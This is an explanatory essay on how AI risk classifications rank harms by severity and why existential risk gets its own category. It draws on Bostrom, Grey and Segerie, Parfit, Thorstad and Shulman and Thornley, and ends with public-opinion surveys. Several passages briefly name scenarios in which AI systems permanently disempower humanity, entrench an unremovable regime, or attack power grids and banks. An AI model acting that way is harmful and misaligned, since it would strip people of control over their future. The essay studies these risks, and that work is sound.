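# Why AI risk classifications put existential risk in a category of its own

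## How AI risks are sorted by severity, and where existential risk stands

A risk classification divides possible harms into groups, so that people can compare them and decide which to work on first. Many such classifications now exist for artificial intelligence. Some of the harms they cover have already happened to particular people, as when a driverless car crashes or a lender's algorithm rejects applicants it should have accepted. Others have never happened, and the largest of these is the end of humanity. A good number of classifications put that event and a few equally permanent ones in a separate category, called existential risk, and rank it above all others. The usual argument for doing so is that such an event would destroy the whole future as well as the present, and that nobody could repair the damage afterwards.

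AI risks can be sorted by cause or by severity. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), for example, sorts harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they meant any harm. Sorting by severity means ranking harms by how bad they would be, however they came about.

Risks with the same type of cause can differ greatly in severity. Critch and Russell call one type diffusion of responsibility, where no single party is accountable for the outcome. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. Their fictional example is a web of fully automated companies that trade with one another, stop needing human customers, and use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the worst ending,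 humanity dies out. Sorting risks by cause helps identify where to intervene, but existential risk is a category based on severity.

### Three levels of harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets out a three-level severity scale. Grey and Segerie, who both work at the French Center for AI Safety, wrote it as a textbook chapter, so it is a fair guide to how people in the field teach the subject. They also divide risks by cause, but keep that division separate from the scale.

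The least severe risks are individual and local, affecting only particular people or communities. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, a public record of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Their examples include car crashes, leaks of private data, and hiring software that disadvantages some applicants. A failure that knocks out a city's traffic management or a region's electricity also belongs at this level. Grey and Segerie estimate that such risks already harm between thousands and hundreds of thousands of people.

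The next level is catastrophic risk, a term Grey and Segerie use once a harm is widespread and the number of people affected approaches 10% of the world's population, provided that humanity could eventually recover. This level overlaps with an older term, global catastrophic risk, which has no agreed definition but often refers to the death of about a tenth of humanity, whether or not recovery follows. Grey and Segerie's historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The 1918 deaths were roughly 3 to 6% of everyone then alive, so the pandemic would miss a 10% threshold for deaths but easily pass one for people affected.

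The AI examples at this level also depend on the looser count. They include automation that throws whole economies into crisis, AI-enabled surveillance that lets a government control hundreds of millions of people, and a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system. None of these would necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, and the cyberattack would not directly affect that many people unless the nation were China or India, so the 10% figure is best read as a rough marker of size.

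The most severe risks in Grey and Segerie's classification are existential risks, from which humanity "could never recover its full potential". They name three AI scenarios: advanced systems permanently disempower humanity, a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove, and humanity goes extinct.

The scale separates local harms from catastrophic ones by how many people they affect, and catastrophic harms from existential ones by recoverability, which is whether humanity could later restore what it lost. The number of people affected is never enough on its own to make a harm existential. A war that killed half of humanity would still be catastrophic if the survivors could rebuild, while a change that killed nobody could be existential if it permanently closed off humanity's prospects.

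### What the word "existential" covers

Most of these schemes rely on a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic, permanent loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, as distinct from the risk of it.

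In Bostrom's definition, "premature" means before humanity reaches technological maturity, the stage at which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom would not count it as a catastrophe in itself if evolution or technology changed humanity's descendants so much that a biologist would call them a new species, and he thinks this might be a very good thing. The loss of potential must also be both permanent and drastic, which rules out a collapse followed by recovery, as well as a small loss that lasts forever.

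Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe that Bostrom distinguishes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies much the same idea to AI and names three final states: human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse, and permanent disempowerment. It defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over where civilization goes and any realistic means of regaining it. People might survive this and even live in material comfort.

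Sienicki and Sienicki also give three conditions that a very large disaster must meet to count as non-existential. People must survive, enough of civilization's capacity must remain or be restorable, and people must keep meaningful control over their own affairs or be able to regain it. All three are necessary because humanity could avoid extinction and still be disempowered. The conditions also set a burden of proof. Evidence that AI could badly disrupt the world does not establish the stronger claim that it could cause an outcome nobody can reverse.

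### Bostrom's first grid

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local group, or the whole of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member of that group. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of coping with it, while a terminal harm either kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six types of risk. Existential risk is the type that is terminal for all of humanity, and it is the only one for which Bostrom gave no example.

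| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

A "terminal" harm can leave its victims alive. Bostrom's personal examples include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and his local examples include permanent enslavement. The same reasoning applies to the top row, so existential risk included more than extinction from the start.

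Bostrom's "endurable" category covers some of the worst things people can imagine, including a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade. Both would be horrible, and for many individuals and persecuted peoples they would be terminal. They count as endurable because the classification considers humanity as a whole, which could eventually recover. Bostrom added that calling a global risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor.

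### The larger grid of 2013

Ageing reveals a gap in the six types. It affects everyone alive and ends in their death. Read literally, the 2002 grid makes ageing look both global and terminal, and therefore an existential risk, even though humanity continues from one generation to the next. *A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes this problem to confusing a lineage with its members, since ageing destroys the members but leaves the lineage intact. A grid that measures scope only by the number of people alive at one time cannot show this difference, which the article gives as Bostrom's reason for extending the scale across generations.

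The 2013 grid has five levels of scope. *Personal* and *local* are unchanged, and local covers either a region or a distinct group. *Global* means all or most of the people alive. A *trans-generational* harm affects humanity for many generations, and a *pan-generational* harm affects all or almost all future generations. Bostrom renamed intensity "severity" and gave it three levels. An *imperceptible* harm is barely noticeable. An *endurable* harm does significant damage without completely ruining quality of life. A *crushing* harm causes death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life.

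The grid has five levels of scope and three of severity, making fifteen cells. Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity, which puts them in a single corner of the grid as drawn. Bostrom wrote "at least" because both axes could extend further. Scope might become cosmic, if a disaster also ruined the chances of intelligent life arising elsewhere in the part of the universe that humanity could affect. Severity might become hellish, if there are conditions much worse than death. Bostrom mentions these possibilities in a note and does not pursue them.

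A risk counts as existential on the chart only if it is both pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. A trivial loss that affected every future generation would have the widest scope on the chart, but it would not be severe enough to qualify. A disaster that killed most people alive would be crushing, but its scope would not be pan-generational if later generations lived well.

In 2002, "terminal" described both how badly a harm hurt each person and whether the group could ever recover. The larger 2013 grid moves humanity's recovery onto the scope axis, which now includes time. A harm is trans-generational if humanity recovers after two centuries and pan-generational if it never recovers. Recoverability therefore marks the boundary of the existential risk category, although it has no axis of its own.

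The ordering rests on Bostrom's explicit assumption that people's lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across lives, and that it does not depend on when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He calls this a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and does not try to resolve the deeper disagreements. A person who gave no weight to future people would have little reason to rank a pan-generational harm above a global one.

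### Five AI examples on the grid

Bostrom's definitions are clear enough to classify AI harms, although neither of his charts deals with AI in particular. The table below classifies five cases and leaves out the imperceptible column because none of them belongs there.

| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | | Permanent disempowerment |
| Trans-generational | | |
| Global | A decade of mass unemployment | A temporary global tyranny |
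| Local | A regional power failure | |
| Personal | A biased hiring tool, for one applicant | |

The biased hiring tool denies an applicant a job he or she deserved. This can do real damage, but people usually find other work, so the harm is endurable. If many employers buy the same software and it rejects members of one ethnic group, the scope rises from personal to local, because Bostrom's local category includes distinct groups. A regional power failure is also local, because it affects one geographic area. It may kill some people, such as patients who depend on electrical equipment, and for them the harm is crushing. For the region as a whole it is endurable, because the power comes back.

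Grey and Segerie put mass unemployment from AI at their catastrophic level, with social unrest and political upheaval as its consequences. A decade of mass unemployment would be global in scope if automation caused it in most countries at once, but ten years is well within one generation, and economies can recover. If it lasted a century, the scope would become trans-generational, and the severity might also rise, since people who never had work, income or prospects would have suffered a permanent loss.

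The temporary tyranny is the hardest of the five to place on the severity axis. Bostrom called the decade-long Reich endurable in 2002. Under the 2013 definitions it is arguably crushing, because such a regime kills people and ruins many other lives for good. The table classes it as crushing, but it is still not an existential risk, because it ends. If the same regime used AI surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible, life under it in the first ten years might be exactly as bad, but its longer duration alone would move it to the top row, as one of Grey and Segerie's existential scenarios.

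Permanent disempowerment is pan-generational by definition. Its severity is less clear, because Sienicki and Sienicki allow for people who have lost all say over the future and still live comfortably. Such people are not obviously crushed if their lives are compared with lives today. Their disempowerment still belongs in the existential category because Bostrom defines that category by the loss of what humanity could otherwise have become.

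### Two meanings of "societal-scale"

The common phrase "societal-scale risk" causes confusion because it covers more than one of these levels. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and the word "other" makes extinction one of those risks. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed the statement in May 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

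The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, regularly uses "societal-scale risk" in a wide sense that includes extinction. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes the organisation's mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI". Since the Center hosts the statement on extinction, that mission presumably covers extinction too. Critch and Russell also use the phrase broadly. They contrast societal-scale risks with harm to individual persons, but count harms to individuals as societal-scale once they are widespread enough. Their usage covers both the flash crash and the end of humanity.

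Other classifications list societal and existential risks as separate categories. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of how news media cover the negative effects of AI, societal risks make up about 31% of the count and existential risks about 3.5%. The larger figure does not include the smaller one, as it would if "societal" were used in the wide sense. The study also defines existential risk more loosely than Bostrom does, as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilization, even if the collapse is not permanent.

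From here on, "societal-scale harm" means only harm to a whole society, or to the world, from which recovery is possible. Pandemics and nuclear war are causes that could each lead to either societal-scale harm or existential catastrophe, so they don't belong to either category themselves. Bostrom argued in 2002 that an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have permanently destroyed humanity's potential, while a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not.

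### Worse if it happens, whatever the odds

A severity scale puts existential risk at the top because of how bad the event would be, regardless of how likely it is. Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk with three variables: scope, severity and probability. His chart plots scope against severity, and probability would be a third axis rising out of the page. He writes that risks become more serious toward the upper right of the grid, "holding probability constant".

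Suppose, for illustration, that an existential catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening this century and a decade of mass unemployment has one chance in two. The severity scale ranks the existential catastrophe higher regardless of these probabilities. A government with a limited budget also has to consider probability. It can calculate the expected value of each policy by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The answer then depends on how large a loss the government assigns to the existential catastrophe. Bostrom assigns an enormous one because he counts the future lives that would never exist.

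Bostrom uses "probability" to mean how much confidence a reasonable person should have that an event will happen, given the evidence available at the time. The probability of a disaster can therefore change while its place on the grid stays the same. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere, a disaster that belongs in the top corner of the grid. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at that moment because the knowledge of the day left some room for doubt.

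The question returned to public attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by someone resigning from OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Politicians from both main US parties also took up the warning.

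Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about future systems. According to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", and that the worst current models could do was hack into something and cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Hubinger also said that current models were not an extinction threat. In the grid's terms, they thought endurable harm was already possible and existential danger was some years away.

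Press coverage was less careful to separate levels of severity. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, published the same month, includes among its "doomsday scenarios" a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and attacks power grids, water systems and banks. The article concedes that such attacks might cause chaos and cost lives without ending humanity, which makes them a societal-scale harm. It also quotes the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who thinks the extinction arguments "just don't really hold water" and calls them science fiction. His objection is about probability, so one can accept it in full and still agree that extinction would be worse than any blackout.

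## The argument from the lost future

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction as far worse than any other disaster. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to choose the first, and psychologists later tested this guess. He thought the second was "very much greater".

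If only the living count, the majority is right. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, which is 99 times the additional 80 million deaths in the war that kills everyone.

Parfit's answer depends on what could happen after the war. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. Extinction would eliminate the rest of that history, while the survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could still live it.

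Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Other people care less about total happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would also find extinction far worse than a war that killed 99% of people, because they could expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. His favourite example was his own subject, ethics without religion, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

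### From a billion years to 10^16 lives

Bostrom quantified this by supposing that the Earth can sustain a billion people for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of about a century each. With those lives included, the second step in Parfit's comparison is about 1.3 million times as large as the first.

Bostrom considers this a conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gives him lower bounds of 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^54 years of experience in computer-based minds. The argument doesn't depend on these larger figures, which rest on much more speculative technology.

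On the conservative figure of 10^16 future lives, cutting existential risk by just a millionth of a percentage point has the same expected value as saving 100 million lives (10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8). Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually put avoiding existential catastrophe first, a rule of thumb he calls maxipok.

The calculation assumes, as Bostrom's grid does, that value adds up across lives and that future lives count as much as present ones. The second assumption is more controversial because it puts a happy life that never begins on the same scale as a life cut short by war.

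Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. If their chance of recovering is p, and the 10^16 future lives are lost without recovery, then the step from peace to the 99% war includes an expected loss of (1 − p) × 10^16 lives. The step from that war to extinction includes a loss of p × 10^16. The second loss is larger only if p is above about one half. It is nine times as large at p = 90% and about 99 times as large at 99%. For it to be a million times as large, recovery must be almost certain.

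Doubts about recovery weaken the number more than they weaken the category. A war from which the survivors never recovered would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so these doubts are a reason to think that the 99% war might belong in the top category too.

### Thorstad's shorter future

The figure of 10^16 lives is the number of people who could live on Earth over the next billion years if humanity survived that long. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely have little reason to expect such a long future. He starts from a model by another philosopher, Toby Ord, which he calls the Simple Model. In this model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

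The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 0.8/0.2, or 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries. The 20% figure is close to what worried experts believe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for extinction.

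Surprisingly, the model implies that the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A policy that cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity survives, the expected total value of this century and everything after it is v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, because r cancels. A higher risk means the policy removes more danger, but it also shortens the future that the policy protects.

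Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth one century. But a reduction of one percentage point is worth less the more pessimistic one is about the risk. It is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk starts at 20%, and half a century if it starts at 2%.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's billion people. A constant 20% risk reduces the expected number of future lives from 10^16 to about 4 billion, and a 0.1% risk to about a trillion. The table below uses these figures in Parfit's comparison, again assuming that the survivors of the 99% war recover.

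| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Peace to 99% war | 99% war to extinction | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives not counted | 0 | 7.92 billion | 80 million | 0.01 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 7.92 billion | 4.08 billion | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 7.92 billion | 1 trillion | 126 |
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 7.92 billion | 10^16 | 1.3 million |

At a 20% risk, the second step is only half as large as the first, so Parfit's judgment is wrong on these numbers. It is right if the Earth holds ten billion people instead of one billion, but even then the second step is only about five times as large as the first. Extinction is the worst of the three outcomes in every row, because it includes all the deaths of the 99% war and more. But a category of its own suggests a difference in kind, and a factor of five is hard to describe as one. The second step becomes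 enormously larger than the first only if humanity would otherwise be very safe.

Thorstad also questions whether Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a small change. Bostrom's calculation uses the cumulative risk over the billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk per century must fall below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' 20%. People alive today may be able to reduce the danger in their own century, but they have very little control over the danger a million centuries from now.

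### What happens when the model is relaxed

The Simple Model leaves out growth. Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will be alive, or because they will live better. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under several patterns of growth, measured in present-day centuries:

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
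|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row might describe a civilization that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. Growth can produce the huge values that Bostrom's argument depends on, but mostly where the risk is already low. Making the policy's effect permanent helps less than one might expect. With no growth and a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

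Someone who thinks the risk is high can best reply that it won't stay high. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. With a later risk of 0.1%, the same cut is worth only 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and 0.1 centuries if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

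Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he finds them vague about how this would cut the risk by the factor of hundreds or more that the argument needs. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but less so against an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence, which could also reach Mars. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks.

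This is a large omission for AI. If AI could make later centuries safe, a catastrophe before then would deprive humanity of a very long future, and Parfit's second step would again be enormous. The same arrangement could also go badly wrong, since Grey and Segerie list a single power that nobody can remove among their existential scenarios.

Falling birth rates are a separate problem for the 10^16 figure. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which worldwide fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. If the survivors of the 99% war also had too few children to replace themselves, the war would eliminate 99% of the living and about 99% of future births, and the first step would again be 99 times as large as the second. Nobody can forecast birth rates over many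 centuries with much confidence, and the survivors of a collapse might well have large families. But the projection shows that Parfit's argument works only if recovery includes a growing population.

### Whether unborn people can lose anything

All of these calculations count a life that never begins as a loss. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree, because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and someone who never exists can't be deprived of a life. On this view, extinction would be terrible because of the fear, the pain and the billions of deaths, and the only difference between Parfit's two wars would be the 80 million extra deaths.

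Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views on human extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On a further-loss view, the end of humanity is bad in addition to the deaths. If a superintelligence killed everyone, someone with an equivalence view would object to the killing but would not count the absence of future people as a further loss.

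Parfit later described a case in which humanity ends without anyone being killed. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, he imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by never having children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. If nobody is worse off, a strict person-affecting view gives no grounds for objecting. Some people will accept that. Anyone who thinks something important has been lost needs a principle that goes beyond harm to particular people.

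Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so change which people are born. A policy that uses up natural resources may leave people in later centuries with poorer lives, but those particular people would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. It still seems wrong, and Parfit concluded that a person-affecting principle, which judges a policy by whether it makes particular people better or worse off, could not explain why.

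Parfit admitted that he had not found a satisfactory replacement for person-affecting views. Adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Rejecting person-affecting views is therefore not yet enough to justify counting 10^16 possible lives at full value.

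Many people's intuitions fall in between. They think creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person doesn't make it better. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It appears to favour extinction, because any large future will contain some miserable lives, and the happy ones can't make up for them.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this doesn't follow. Imagine a world with one person, whose welfare is 5. According to the asymmetry, adding a second person with a welfare of 1 is neutral, so it doesn't make the world worse. Changing the two welfare levels from 5 and 1 to 4 and 4 is then an improvement, because the total is higher and the two people are equal. The final world is therefore no worse than the original, even though the first person has lost a unit of welfare. In this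 case, a bad change combined with a neutral one did not make the world worse overall. Similarly, the miserable lives in a large future need not make it worse than extinction if it also contains many good lives.

The same reasoning makes it hard for defenders of the asymmetry to show that extinction would be worse than survival, though it doesn't show that extinction would be good. If neutral additions can cancel something bad, they can also cancel something good. A defender might point to some other benefit of survival, such as the continuation of science, and find that adding billions of neutral lives cancels it.

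### Views that put suffering first

Negative utilitarianism goes further and judges outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. In 1958 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that it would favour using a weapon that killed all human beings instantly and painlessly, since everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on. Mogensen points out that Smart's argument leaves out animals. Human extinction would end human suffering, but total suffering could still rise if the animals left behind suffered more as a result.

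Few philosophers now defend negative utilitarianism, but many take seriously the idea that suffering matters in a way that the absence of happiness does not. Some also expect humanity to treat other creatures badly. Mogensen cites Todd May, who thinks human extinction might be morally desirable because people torment so many animals and will probably continue to. Similar worries apply to digital minds, if people treat them mainly as tools.

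A severity scale built on these views would put futures full of suffering at the top, and extinction might come well below them. Bostrom counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, but his definition doesn't require the event to be bad overall, and he allows that some extinctions might be relatively benign on some theories of value. A person who puts suffering first can therefore agree with him about which events are existential catastrophes and still reject the claim that all of them are worse than everything else.

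### Reasons for survival that don't count lives

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends the importance of humanity's survival without adding up future happiness. His argument, as it appears in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, starts from how people would likely react to a doomsday scenario. In his best-known version, a person will live a normal lifespan but knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. Scheffler thinks many of the things people care about would then lose their point. For example, a researcher might see little reason to keep working on a cancer treatment that would take decades to develop. Scheffler concludes that humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten people's ability to value things far more than their own deaths do.

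Scheffler's argument separates extinction from a war that kills 99% of people, because a future with survivors could still give present projects a purpose. But the loss he describes falls on people who know that the end is coming, and a surprise extinction would leave them no time to lose interest in their work. His argument also does little to show how much worse it would be to lose a billion years than ten thousand.

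Johann Frick, another philosopher, holds that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response to something valuable is to preserve it, much as people preserve a great work of art. On this view extinction is a distinct kind of loss, since humanity would still exist if it shrank to 1% of its size. Mogensen thinks this argument gives survival less support than its defenders claim. One problem is that continuing humanity means creating a great many people, and if adding their lives is neutral, those additions might cancel the value of keeping humanity in existence.

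A view like Frick's may also change which outcomes belong in the category. Mogensen notes that someone who wants to conserve what already exists will naturally care about descendants who resemble present people in mind and body. On this view, if successors with radically different minds replaced humanity, that might count as the end of humanity. Bostrom would not count it that way, as long as the successors had a good future.

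Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for continuing the species come from the attachments and projects of whichever generations come last, who will have lives to finish and things they want to see continue. He thinks the impartial reasons will probably turn against survival eventually, so our descendants may face a conflict between their own attachments and a duty to bring the species to an end. Reasons based on attachment support going on for now, but they don't support adding up the value of the next billion years.

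### What present lives alone can justify

A person can reject every argument for the value of future lives and still want governments to do much more about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit methods that US agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they put the combined risk at about 17% over the coming century, or 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

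They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They estimate that the whole set would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, so the measures reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
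- Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

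The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Nobody has measured it, and Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. On their cautious figures, the programme pays for itself only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI disaster is tiny could reasonably expect a smaller reduction. Their case for pandemic prevention is stronger, because they think it would pay for itself just by reducing the risk of another pandemic as damaging as COVID-19.

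Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the one from the lost future, partly because the lost-future argument would require too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley also think that appealing to the lost future would add little, since the most effective ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

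Their argument supports preventing catastrophes but gives little reason to put extinction in a separate category. Their threshold is 5 billion deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. By their accounting, a war that killed everyone would be about 1% worse than Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, and a catastrophe that left everyone alive but permanently disempowered would not meet the threshold.

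Giving more weight to the lost future also changes a government's priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. A government that counts present lives has good reason to spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, while one that cares mainly about the lost future would move some of that money to AI and pandemics.

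Refuges show the difference between the two arguments most clearly. A well-stocked shelter might let a few thousand people survive a disaster and rebuild, but it would save hardly anyone alive today, so it does poorly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On Parfit's argument, it could be one of the most valuable things a government ever built. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding refuges according to how much citizens value humanity's survival for its own sake. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion annually.

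## How the public judges extinction and warnings about it

Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking about 2,500 people, mostly members of the public in Britain and the United States, and found that he was right.

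Of 183 Americans surveyed, 78% called human extinction bad. Asked how strongly it needs to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that the survivors could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. If only deaths count, the first difference is four times the second. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad".

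### Five versions of Parfit's question

The British experiment randomly assigned each of its 1,251 participants to one of five versions. The first used the plain wording above. The second replaced people with zebras, whose disappearance would hardly affect humans. In the third, the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile but killed nobody. The fourth used the plain wording plus a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. In the fifth, survival led to a very long future with no wars or crime and much happier people.

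Schubert and colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans and two of them with 196 Oxford students. They also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, mainly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

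| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

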